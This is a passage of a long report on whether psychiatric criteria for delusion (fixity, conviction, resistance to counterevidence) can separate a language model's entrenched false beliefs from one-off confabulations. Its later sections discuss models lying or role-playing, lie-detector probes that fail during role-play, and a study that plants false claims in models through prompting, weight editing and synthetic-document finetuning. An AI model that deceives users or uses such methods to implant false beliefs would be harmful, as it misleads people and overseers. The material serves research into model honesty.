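# Telling a Language Model's Entrenched False Beliefs from One-Off Confabulations

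## What are delusions and confabulations, and why apply the words to language models?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text, one small piece at a time. It can answer questions and draft documents this way, but some of what it produces is false. False or unsupported output is usually called *hallucination*, a term that covers errors that behave very differently. A model may make up an answer that would be different on the next attempt. It may also give a false answer that comes back whenever someone asks, affects its answers to related questions and persists after correction. Psychiatrists draw a related distinction between patients who confabulate, filling gaps in memory with invented details, and patients with delusions, who hold to a belief against all evidence. The question is whether the criteria psychiatrists use to define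 a delusion can also distinguish the two kinds of model error.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Such errors are confabulations in a narrow sense, meaning false answers that the model makes up because it lacks the knowledge, and that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices).

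The seahorse emoji is an example of a false answer that recurred. No such emoji has ever existed. In 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT, when asked about it, tended to confirm that it existed and then print a string of wrong symbols. According to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, GPT-5 and Claude both failed on the question, while Gemini and Meta AI got it right. In the replies that Futurism quoted, ChatGPT repeatedly claimed that the emoji exists, but the symbol it offered as proof changed from a horse to a unicorn to a dragon, and it immediately took some of these back. Newer models mostly answer correctly. Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji* polled four models, and three said no, while Grok 4.20 said yes and invented a code number for the symbol.

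The seahorse claim is a candidate for an *entrenched false belief*, which is a false claim that a model asserts stably, uses in other reasoning and keeps when challenged. The anecdotes are evidence of stability at most. Some cases fall between entrenched beliefs and one-off confabulations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct count is one, so the model was wrong every time, but its answer varied.

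### The clinical definitions

The standard definitions of delusion come from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD).

The older DSM definition of a delusion appears in the fourth edition and in the glossary of the fifth, from 2013. It describes a false belief about external reality that is based on a faulty inference and firmly held even though almost everyone else disagrees and there is obvious proof against it. The belief must also be "not one ordinarily accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture". The manual gives an article of religious faith as an example of a belief this excludes.

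The current edition, the DSM-5-TR, defines delusions more briefly, as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues' *An Echo Chamber of One*, 2026). The definition no longer mentions falsity or faulty inference, and culture now matters only for bizarre delusions, which are implausible and make no sense to people of the same culture. *I was trying to save the world*, a study of delusion-like ideas among Western practitioners of Buddhist meditation, calls this definition rather broad because it could include religious beliefs and conspiracy theories that few people would call delusional. According to the fifth edition's 2013 text, a delusion is sometimes hard to distinguish from a strongly held idea, and the difference depends partly on how convinced the person remains despite contrary evidence.

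The ICD-11 wording, which CISMeF's *Delusion* reproduces in a French catalogue of medical terms, keeps more of the old definition. It defines a delusion as a belief that is "demonstrably untrue or not shared by others", that the person holds with conviction, and that contrary experience or evidence does not change, or changes "only briefly". It also includes the culture clause. The word "briefly" matters for language models because it allows for a belief that changes under argument and later returns.

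Confabulation has a separate entry in the ICD-11. Find-A-Code's version, *MB21.3 Confabulation* (2025), defines it as filling memory gaps with "fabricated, distorted, or misinterpreted memories" about oneself or the world, with no conscious intention to deceive. StatPearls, a medical reference work, gives its nickname as "honest lying", because the patient believes the statement is true. Clinicians see it most often in severe memory impairment, such as dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, and the false memories range from small inaccuracies to long, detailed stories.

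The definition of delusion concerns how a person holds a belief, while that of confabulation concerns where a statement comes from. The ICD-11 entry for confabulation does not specify how long the false memory must last, so a patient who filled a gap in memory with an invention and then defended it for years would seem to fit both entries. Clinical evidence is therefore needed to determine whether the criteria for delusion separate the two conditions in actual patients.

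Four criteria in these definitions have a counterpart that researchers can look for in a model:

- Fixity: the same claim returns across repeated samples, different wordings, separate conversations and time.
- Conviction: the model is confident in the claim, as judged by the probabilities it assigns, by the agreement between its answers or by its own statement of confidence.
- Resistance to counterevidence: the model keeps the claim when someone shows it good evidence against it, as distinct from merely pressing it to agree.
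- Not being shared by one's culture: other people, or perhaps other models, do not hold the same false belief.

Clinicians often treat the first three as one. Hopkins Guides' *Delusions*, for instance, explains "fixed" to mean that the patient is certain and no argument persuades them. A model can show one of the three without the others, so each needs its own test. The fourth is hard to apply, since many people also falsely remember a seahorse emoji.

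Falsity is not on the list because it doesn't distinguish delusions from confabulations. An invented birthday and a non-existent emoji are equally false. Falsity also does little to distinguish people with delusions from healthy people. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* notes that healthy people also commonly form beliefs at odds with the evidence.

### How a language model produces an answer

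Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce errors. Both stages adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. The weights normally stay fixed after training. They do not form a table of facts, so there is no entry for Adam Kalai's birthday that could be marked as blank.

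To answer a question, the model computes a score for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in accordance with them, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance there is in the draw. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

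$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one date a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature zero, the software by convention picks the most probable token, so the model always outputs the first date.

A model that is almost evenly split between two guesses can still give the same answer every time at temperature zero, so repetition at that setting is not evidence that a belief is fixed. Experimenters also need to sample answers at a higher temperature. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take the model's answer at temperature zero and draw fifteen more at temperature 0.5. They call an error *self-consistent* only if the answer is wrong and all sixteen answers mean the same thing. Other researchers use semantic entropy, a graded measure of how widely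 the sampled answers spread over different meanings.

A model's answer depends on both its weights and its *context*, the text it is processing: the question, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any attached documents. When a user corrects a model, the correction becomes part of the context but doesn't change the weights. The next conversation starts without it, unless the product saves notes between sessions, as some versions of ChatGPT do.

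A model can therefore accept a correction from one user and repeat the falsehood to the next, which looks much like the belief that changes "only briefly" in the ICD-11. But ignorance can also return after a correction. If someone told DeepSeek-V3 the right birthday and then opened a new conversation, it would presumably go back to guessing, so a return to error counts towards fixity only if the model repeats the same false claim.

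*Retrieval* also works through the context, with software searching the web or a collection of documents and adding what it finds. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, by Opper, polled five models, which all answered no. One of them, Sonar Pro, supported its answer with a quotation from the reference site Emojipedia. A correct answer based on retrieved text reveals little about what the weights alone would have produced. Kalai and colleagues avoided this problem when they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. None searched the web, and they gave three different titles, all wrong.

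*Finetuning*, by contrast, is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. It changes the weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. It can add a false claim to a model or remove one.

### How the words came into AI

The first of these terms was *hallucination*, which researchers in language processing used for text that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary containing things that the original article did not. After large language models appeared, researchers extended it to factual errors, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish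 hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. Tan and colleagues avoid the word because they consider it ambiguous, and write "error detection" instead.

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that language models make things up, but have no sensory experiences to mistake for reality. They propose replacing the word with *confabulation*, though they admit that this term is less well known and less evocative.

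This is persuasive as a point about vocabulary, but their account of the cause is weaker. They suggest that the random element in a model's output probably explains its false details. However, the randomness enters only when the software draws a token, and models also produce falsehoods at temperature zero, including every error that Tan and colleagues studied.

de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer *confabulation* for language models, and keep *hallucination* for speech-recognition systems that transcribe words nobody spoke. The parallel they see is one of behaviour. Patients and models both fill gaps with something coherent, and leading questions make both more likely to do it. They find no likeness in the machinery, since a model has no memory of past episodes and no conscious self whose monitoring could break down.

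They also distinguish confabulation from repeating an error in the training data, which makes a model "simply misinformed." That distinction is hard to apply to the seahorse emoji, because a user would see the same answer in either case. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible explanations from Theia Vogel, who investigated the case on her blog. Models may have picked up the belief from the many people who hold it, which would make them misinformed. Or models and people may have arrived at it separately, because the emoji set has so many other sea creatures that a seahorse seems a safe assumption. In that case, the model would have filled a gap, as a confabulating patient does, though with the same guess each time.

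Other authors use *confabulation* in other ways. *ReFACT* (2025), a collection of test questions about science, uses it for fluent and plausible text with a subtle factual mistake, such as the statement that mitochondria produce glucose. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that persist when they ask a model the same question in many equivalent wordings and at several temperature settings. They call an error a confabulation if the model never gives the right answer and never expresses uncertainty. If any version of the question produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion" instead.

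This almost reverses the narrow sense of the word, in which a confabulation is an answer that changes, but the two usages overlap. Kim and colleagues ask whether the right answer ever appears, regardless of whether the wrong answers agree with one another. A model that gave a different birthday each time, but never the right one, would be confabulating in both senses.

*Delusion* is the most recent of the three words to be applied to language models. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, researchers had already used it for a mismatch between the part of the program that proposes goals and the part that evaluates them. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) then used it for false answers in which a model has unusually high confidence, so confidence is what separates delusions from other false answers. Neither use refers to the delusions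 that some users develop in long exchanges with chatbots, often called "AI psychosis".

Smith and colleagues' objection to *hallucination* also applies to *delusion*. If hallucinating requires perception, being deluded seems to require belief, and whether a language model has beliefs is debatable. The "belief" in *entrenched false belief* therefore means only that, across many situations, the model behaves as if the claim were true. A model could do this without being conscious.

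## Do these criteria separate delusion from confabulation in people?

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after an artery in her brain ruptured. She was convinced that she worked at the hospital and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Both women kept their beliefs even though everything around them indicated that they were not at work.

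Neurologists class such ideas as confabulations because they arise from a memory disorder after brain damage. But they also meet the main criteria for a delusion, since each woman was convinced of something false and kept believing it despite the evidence. So in at least some patients, the criteria for delusion do not rule out confabulation.

### One disorder or two?

Turner and Coltheart (2010), in *Confabulation and delusion*, argue that the two conditions share many features. Patients often hold confabulations with considerable conviction, resist counterevidence and sometimes act on what they say. Like people with delusions, they may also seem unconcerned about the claim or its implications. The false idea may have different sources, such as memory in confabulation and perception or emotion in delusion, but Turner and Coltheart propose that the same safeguard then fails in both.

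They divide this safeguard into two stages. An unconscious process tags suspect ideas, and conscious reasoning then checks them and rejects the false ones. If either stage fails, the person may accept a false idea.

The model is meant to cover two kinds of delusion. Some patients have a strange experience, such as the feeling that an outside power controls their actions, and take it at face value. Others adopt a delusion to explain a strange experience. On one common account, this happens in Capgras delusion, in which patients believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. On this account, they recognise the face but lack the usual emotional response to it, and they explain the missing response by believing that the person is an impostor.

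Confabulations can be primary or secondary. *Stranger than Fiction* gives the example of Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. When someone asked how he already had four children, he falsely replied that he had adopted them. His first claim is a primary confabulation, and the second, which defends it, is a secondary one. Patients with delusions defend their claims in much the same way. *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores, 2021) cites a patient who insisted that his own hand belonged to his doctor. When the doctor asked if he had ever seen a man with three hands, the patient reasoned that the doctor had three arms and so must have three hands.

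The neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman is sceptical about how much any single theory of all confabulations and delusions can explain. He sees a resemblance, though, between confabulation and delusional memory, in which a psychotic patient "remembers" something that never happened. The usual reasons for distinguishing the two conditions are that confabulation is a disorder of memory and delusion one of belief, and that delusions are more systematic and affect more of a person's thinking.

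The second reason holds only for some delusions. Lancellotta and Bortolotti (2019), in *Are clinical delusions adaptive?*, contrast delusions of persecution, which often connect with many of a person's other beliefs, with the delusion that one's reflection is a stranger. A man with the mirror delusion may have no other implausible beliefs, and may even agree that the stranger looks like him. Healthy people also give ill-founded explanations for their own behaviour, which some researchers call confabulations too, and these often fit well with the rest of their beliefs.

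The first reason is better supported. Clinical confabulation involves a distorted or invented memory, which delusion need not. But some cases are borderline. Gerrans (2014), in *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu*, discusses patients who have something like déjà vu in a new place and then invent an earlier visit to explain it. A patient who kept insisting on the visit might be diagnosed with a delusion. Langdon and Turner (2010), in *Delusion and confabulation*, add that two conditions with different causes may still share a psychological mechanism. According to StatPearls, research into the motivations behind delusion and confabulation has not separated them, and they may lie on one spectrum.

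*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) defines confabulation entirely by its origin. On this account, a confabulated memory does not depend in the right way on an earlier representation of the event, though it can be true by luck. Delusions can also be true by luck, as when a man with delusional jealousy has a wife who is in fact unfaithful.

This dispute is about causes, which the four criteria for delusion leave out. Even if Kopelman is right that the causes differ, a clinician who checked only these criteria could mistake a stubborn confabulation for a delusion.

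### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Not all confabulations are stubborn. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, credit Kopelman with an influential distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation. A provoked confabulation is a response to a question. For example, a patient who doesn't know the name of the 44th president of the United States might give a wrong name when asked, instead of saying "I don't know". A spontaneous confabulation comes unprompted, for instance in conversation over dinner.

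Many cases fit neither category well, so Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, tested for four forms in 29 patients with amnesia:

- Intrusions are false words that a patient adds when recalling a list.
- Momentary confabulations are false memories that a patient reports in conversation, usually in answer to a question.
- Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations are ones that the patient also acts on, while being confused about the time, the place or their situation.
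- Fantastic confabulations are nonsensical stories, such as one patient's account of armed soldiers landing in his garden by helicopter.

Ten patients acted on their confabulations. Five repeatedly tried to leave for work. Another believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who regularly visited him in the hospital.

The researchers measured the tendency to fill gaps in memory by mixing real questions with questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is princess Lolita?" Patients who answered more of the questions about nonexistent things also tended to produce more momentary confabulations. But in earlier work by the same group, patients who acted on their confabulations were no more likely than others to invent an answer. Filling gaps may therefore explain some confabulations, but probably not the ones that most resemble delusions.

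Schnider attributes those to a failure of *reality filtering*, the process by which the brain determines whether a memory applies to the present. In his test, the patient looks through a long series of pictures and points out any that repeat. This is easy the first time, because only the repeats look familiar. The patient then sees the same set again and must pick out only the pictures that have already appeared in the current round. Every picture now looks familiar, so the patient can't use familiarity to identify the repeats.

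Healthy people find the second round easy, and patients with amnesia who do not confabulate do no worse than in the first. Patients who act on their confabulations make many more false identifications in the second round, even when it comes 30 to 60 minutes after the first. The more their errors increase, the more questions they get wrong about the date, the place and their situation. When patients recovered the ability to do the task, they also stopped confabulating and regained their sense of time and place.

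Electrical recordings in healthy people suggest that the filter acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory becomes active, before the person has recognised what it is. This would make it more like the unconscious stage of Turner and Coltheart's model than the conscious one. On this account, the retired psychiatrist's memories of working life felt as though they applied to the present, and she had not weighed the evidence and rejected it.

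Dalla Barba and La Corte dispute parts of this account. They point out that spontaneous confabulation can occur without damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the area just above the eyes where Schnider locates the filter, and that researchers have linked confabulation to damage in more than 20 brain areas. In their view, confabulation requires that the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, still work at least in part. Schnider replies that even extensive damage to the hippocampus does not prevent confabulation.

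Many confabulations are thought to come from real habits, and fewer than 5% were bizarre in studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte cite. One patient, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Implausibility is therefore a poor sign of confabulation. Many delusions, such as the belief that a partner is unfaithful, are just as ordinary.

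The changing birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented when asked resemble provoked confabulations, while the psychiatrist's idea is closer to an entrenched false belief. What clinicians call confabulation therefore includes some lasting errors as well as passing ones, and the difference between the two is what matters for language models.

### Do delusions meet the criteria?

The criteria also fit delusions themselves imperfectly. In *Delusional Belief*, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay dispute something in almost every clause of the older DSM definition.

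One problem is that many patients go back and forth between asserting a delusion and doubting it. Flores cites a study of people with schizophrenia whose confidence in their delusions varied over a single day and tended to be lower when they were with others. The older DSM text partly allows for this by describing delusional conviction as a continuum. Even so, a clinician who sees a patient only once may get an unrepresentative answer.

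Resistance to counterevidence is also less absolute than the definitions suggest. Flores distinguishes whether patients change their minds from whether they can. A runner who can cover ten kilometres in under 40 minutes will not manage it when injured. Similarly, she argues, people with delusions can respond rationally to evidence, but something often prevents them. The obstacle may be a bias in reasoning, a wish to keep the belief, or a strange experience that keeps recurring. A man with Capgras delusion feels the lack of emotion every time he looks at his wife, which seems to confirm that she is an impostor.

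One of Flores's examples is a patient known as LU, who believed she was dead. When asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, LU said that her grandmother had her eyes closed and was not moving. LU admitted that her own moving and talking did not fit this description, and became less certain. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. We cannot tell from a single case whether the argument cured her, since she might have recovered anyway.

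Trials of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps patients test their beliefs against evidence, are more informative. Flores cites reviews that found the therapy reduced conviction in delusions, though most effects were small to medium and it does not work for many patients.

In experiments, however, people with schizophrenia revised strongly held beliefs less than other people did when the evidence went against them. Flores replies that they still revised them to some extent. Her claim about ability is hard to refute, because she can attribute any failure to revise a belief to an obstacle. But the criterion requires only the weaker claim that resistance comes in degrees, which the therapy trials support.

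Another objection is that many patients do not act on what they say they believe, a pattern known as *double bookkeeping*. Coltheart and colleagues note that people who claim to be Napoleon rarely try to contact their troops, and that people with Capgras delusion do not try to find the missing spouse. Some philosophers conclude that delusions are not beliefs. One proposal is that the patient only imagines being Napoleon and mistakes this for believing it.

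Coltheart and colleagues reply that beliefs lead to action only in combination with motives, which mental illness can disrupt. Patients may also realise that acting on a delusion could put them in hospital. Yet in a review of 260 people with Capgras delusion that Flores cites, 18% had attacked the supposed impostor. Still, the psychiatrist who left her therapy sessions to see patients acted on her confabulation more consistently than many people act on their delusions, so action distinguishes the two conditions no better than the other criteria do.

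The culture clause exempts widely shared beliefs from counting as delusions. Coltheart and colleagues report an argument against this clause, which is that any bizarre belief formed and maintained in the way typical of delusions should count as one for theoretical purposes, however many people hold it. They still defend the exemption for conventional religion, because without it psychiatrists would have to regard most of the world's population as ill, and because supernatural belief may be a normal product of how human minds evolved.

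Bortolotti, in *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency*, replaces the cultural standard with the judgement of the person interpreting the speaker. On her account, people call a belief delusional when it seems to them implausible, unshakeable and central to the speaker's identity. This applies inside and outside the clinic, so it could include some conspiracy theories. Neither standard helps much in separating delusion from confabulation. A whole culture rarely shares one person's false memory of their own life, so most confabulations meet the cultural standard for delusion as easily as delusions do.

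### How clinicians score a belief

Clinicians can measure a delusion with the *Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale*. An interviewer identifies the patient's main belief over the past week, such as a conviction of being hideously ugly, and scores six aspects of it, each from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 24.

| Aspect | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Certain the belief is false | Certain the belief is true |
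| Perception of others' views | Certain most people find it unrealistic | Certain most people find it realistic |
| Explanation of differing views | Certain the belief is unrealistic or absurd | Certain that others are wrong |
| Fixity | Eager to consider being wrong | Refuses to consider being wrong |
| Attempts to disprove the belief | Always tries, or sees no need because the belief is false | Never tries |
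| Insight | Certain the cause is psychological | Certain the cause is not psychological |

A seventh question, on whether other people take special notice of the patient because of the belief, does not count towards the total.

Suppose a patient is certain of a belief, knows that everyone else finds it unrealistic, and thinks they are all wrong. The patient would score 0 for perception of others' views but could score 4 on each of the other five items, for a total of 20. The fixity score depends on how the patient reacts to the idea of a challenge, and the interviewer does not have to present any evidence. *Targeting reasoning biases in delusions* used a similar method, in which patients imagined evidence against their delusion and said how they would react. People may react to real evidence differently from how they say they would.

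The scale's developers tested it on 50 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, body dysmorphic disorder or a mood disorder with psychotic features. Four raters agreed closely on the scores. When 27 patients repeated the interview six days later, correlations between the first and second scores on each item ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The items also correlated well with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.87.

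The developers proposed classifying a patient as delusional if the total score is at least 18 and the conviction score is the maximum. This rule matched an expert clinician's judgement for 18 of 20 patients with body dysmorphic disorder. It identified all six patients whom the clinician considered delusional, but also two whom the clinician did not. The sample was small, and the rule was compared with only one person's opinion.

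Later studies have mostly supported the scale's reliability. Carbone, Aloi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing belief-related insight in eating disorders*, gave an Italian version to 140 patients and found good internal consistency (0.81 on omega, a measure related to alpha). *Distinguishing delusional beliefs from overvalued ideas in Anorexia Nervosa* reported a lower alpha of 0.67. That study divided scores into three bands: good or fair insight (up to 12), "overvalued ideas" (above 12 and below 18), and delusional belief (18 and above). Carbone and colleagues' three patient groups had average scores from 14.6 to 16.6, all in the middle band.

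Both the developers and Carbone and colleagues found that the six aspects mostly reflect a single underlying factor. This is partly because the developers dropped several questions that correlated poorly with the total. One of these, about extension (how much of the patient's life the belief affects), had a correlation of only 0.09. An older study of 52 people with schizophrenia did measure extension, and found only low correlations between conviction and the other features of their delusions. A person can evidently be certain of a delusion that has little effect on the rest of their life.

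The developers also left out stability over time. It correlated well with the total score, but they thought repeated interviews would measure it better. The Nepean Beliefs Scale does score fluctuation separately. *The Nepean Belief Scale (NBS) as a tool* applied that scale to 38 patients with anorexia and found that 19 had good or fair insight, 15 had overvalued ideas and 4 had beliefs of delusional intensity.

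None of the Brown scale's questions is about memory, so the retired psychiatrist would presumably have scored highly for conviction and fixity. A high score indicates that a belief is firmly entrenched, but finding out whether it began as a confabulation requires other evidence, such as memory tests or a brain scan.

This is a reason to measure each criterion separately and by degree in language models, rather than decide whether a claim is a "delusion". One model might repeat a false claim in almost every conversation but drop it at the first good counterargument. Another might make a false claim only occasionally but keep it each time it is challenged. Both could get the same combined score, even though the first has high fixity and low resistance to counterevidence, and the second has the reverse.

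## When does a model's false statement count as a belief?

Fixity, conviction and resistance to counterevidence are features of beliefs, so they apply to a model's false statement only if the statement expresses a belief. Clinicians can usually assume that a patient's false statement does, although some philosophers doubt that delusions are beliefs. The same assumption about a language model needs evidence, because a model can produce a false sentence for reasons that have little to do with believing it.

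Suppose a model tells a user to bake a cake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). It may treat 450°F as correct whenever baking comes up, which would be a belief in the working sense. It may lack the information and have made up a plausible number. It may be playing a role, perhaps because the user asked to chat with an incompetent chef. Or it may be lying, treating 350°F as correct but giving the wrong figure to mislead the user.

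*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests asking the model the same question many times. The answers will vary widely in meaning if the model is making them up, but will hardly vary if its weights contain the wrong information. However, a model that is deceiving the user or playing a character, such as a bad chef, may also repeat itself. Repetition is therefore evidence against the model making things up, but it does not distinguish belief from lying or role-play.

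Lying and role-play are also hard to separate from each other. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) starts from a common definition of a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false. Since a model can play two characters with opposite beliefs, the paper compares each statement with what the model treats as true in its default role as an assistant. On this definition the bad chef is lying, even though the advice suits the character. That stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, as we don't accuse actors of lying on stage. But the definition does separate both lying and role-play from belief, because in both the model treats the claim as false when it answers as itself.

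This is difficult to detect. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers might train one, for example, to separate true statements from false ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* collected 8,916 responses from three models and found that existing probes failed to detect falsehoods during role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it, which is a further problem for experimenters.

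### Standards for belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers one standard. We take the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational and has certain beliefs and desires. For example, if a man thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry, we predict that he will take an umbrella. On this view, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour well enough, whether or not anyone can find the belief inside it.

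Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into an experiment. They gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. For each of 500 cases in a domain they asked for 16 different outputs. Some requests were for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, could account for all of them. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula was

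$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where α and β describe how the model responds to that type of question. If α is 0 and β is 2, a degree of belief of 0.6 makes the model say yes 69% of the time, and one of 0.9 makes it say yes 99% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put outputs in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence that the stronger models act as if they have beliefs, at least on questions of this kind, but it doesn't rule out role-play. We could also predict the answers of a model that consistently played Aristotle by assuming it believes the Sun goes round the Earth.

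Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief can change considerably as it reasons about a case. Some beliefs may therefore exist only within a single conversation and not be stored in the model's weights, so a false belief counts as entrenched only if it persists across conversations.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They argue that behaviour is a poor guide, partly because researchers cannot pay a model to bet honestly, whereas its activations are fully open to inspection. (Models now also carry out tasks with tools, so there is more behaviour to study than there was in 2024.) They look for an internal marker of truth that satisfies four requirements, each to some degree:

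- Accuracy: the marker is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for logically related sentences and for different wordings. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: the same marker works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the marker in deciding what to write.

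The marker has to be accurate in general but not for every claim, so it can still identify false beliefs. Someone learning an unknown language has to assume that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room, before working out where they are wrong. Likewise, a false claim counts as a belief if the model marks it in the same way as the many true things it has learned.

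No single requirement is enough to identify a belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone. It was more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but when they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probe had evidently picked up something that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences. Requiring only coherence has a similar weakness, because being "believed by most Westerners" can be about as coherent a property as being true.

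Sceptics think it is misguided to look for beliefs in a language model because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2022 that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". *AI and World Models* (2026) states that there are no beliefs inside a language model, and attributes the impression that there are to a human instinct to see a mind in anything that can converse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that on one theory of meaning a model's words can refer to the world, but finds no strong evidence that models have the mental states people ascribe to them.

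Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and we came to track the truth as a by-product. A model might also track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. I find no flaw in this reply, but it shows only that models could have beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein accept.

This report can leave much of this dispute unresolved. Someone who rejects the word "belief" can still agree that a model which writes 450°F into every recipe and produces arguments for it when challenged differs from one that wrote it once.

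### Planting a false belief

Researchers can study that difference by planting a false claim in a model and testing how firmly it takes hold. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They measured *belief depth*, which is how closely a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. The claims had four levels of plausibility, based on the model's existing knowledge and its *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data end.

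| Grade | Claims | Example | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Reports in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed the December 2024 uprising | Nothing in the training data |

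The claim about baking a cake at 450°F was in the egregious group. For every claim, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. They then tried three ways of planting the claim.

*Prompting* gives the model instructions without changing its weights. Another model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one. *Mechanistic editing* changes the part of the weights that seems to store a particular association, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. *Synthetic document finetuning* trains the model further on generated documents that treat the claim as true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers used 40,000 of these documents for each claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web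 pages.

### Does the model use the claim?

The tests of generality measured whether the claim affected the model's answers on tasks that did not directly ask about it. In the downstream tasks, the model did a job such as writing code for a smart oven. The questions about causal implications were about consequences of the claim, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. In the Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity, the model might estimate how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that had absorbed the claim should give a different estimate.

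Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out unclear answers. Prompted and finetuned models both used the planted claims widely, though they used egregious claims less in the downstream tasks. Edited models mostly did not use the planted claims. Finetuning a model on the inverse-cube law even affected its estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars.

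The variety of the documents made a large difference. When the researchers trained on paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about the claim nearly as well but applied it much less in the tests of generality. A model can therefore learn to repeat a claim without connecting it to much else.

The scores for events after the cutoff are less informative. The true events, such as the fall of the Syrian government, were surprising, so even the unaltered model often favoured the false version.

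Generality is also not sufficient for belief, because models given the claim in their prompt passed the test for generality. They could apply the claim thoroughly without treating it as true in any other setting.

### Does the claim survive scrutiny?

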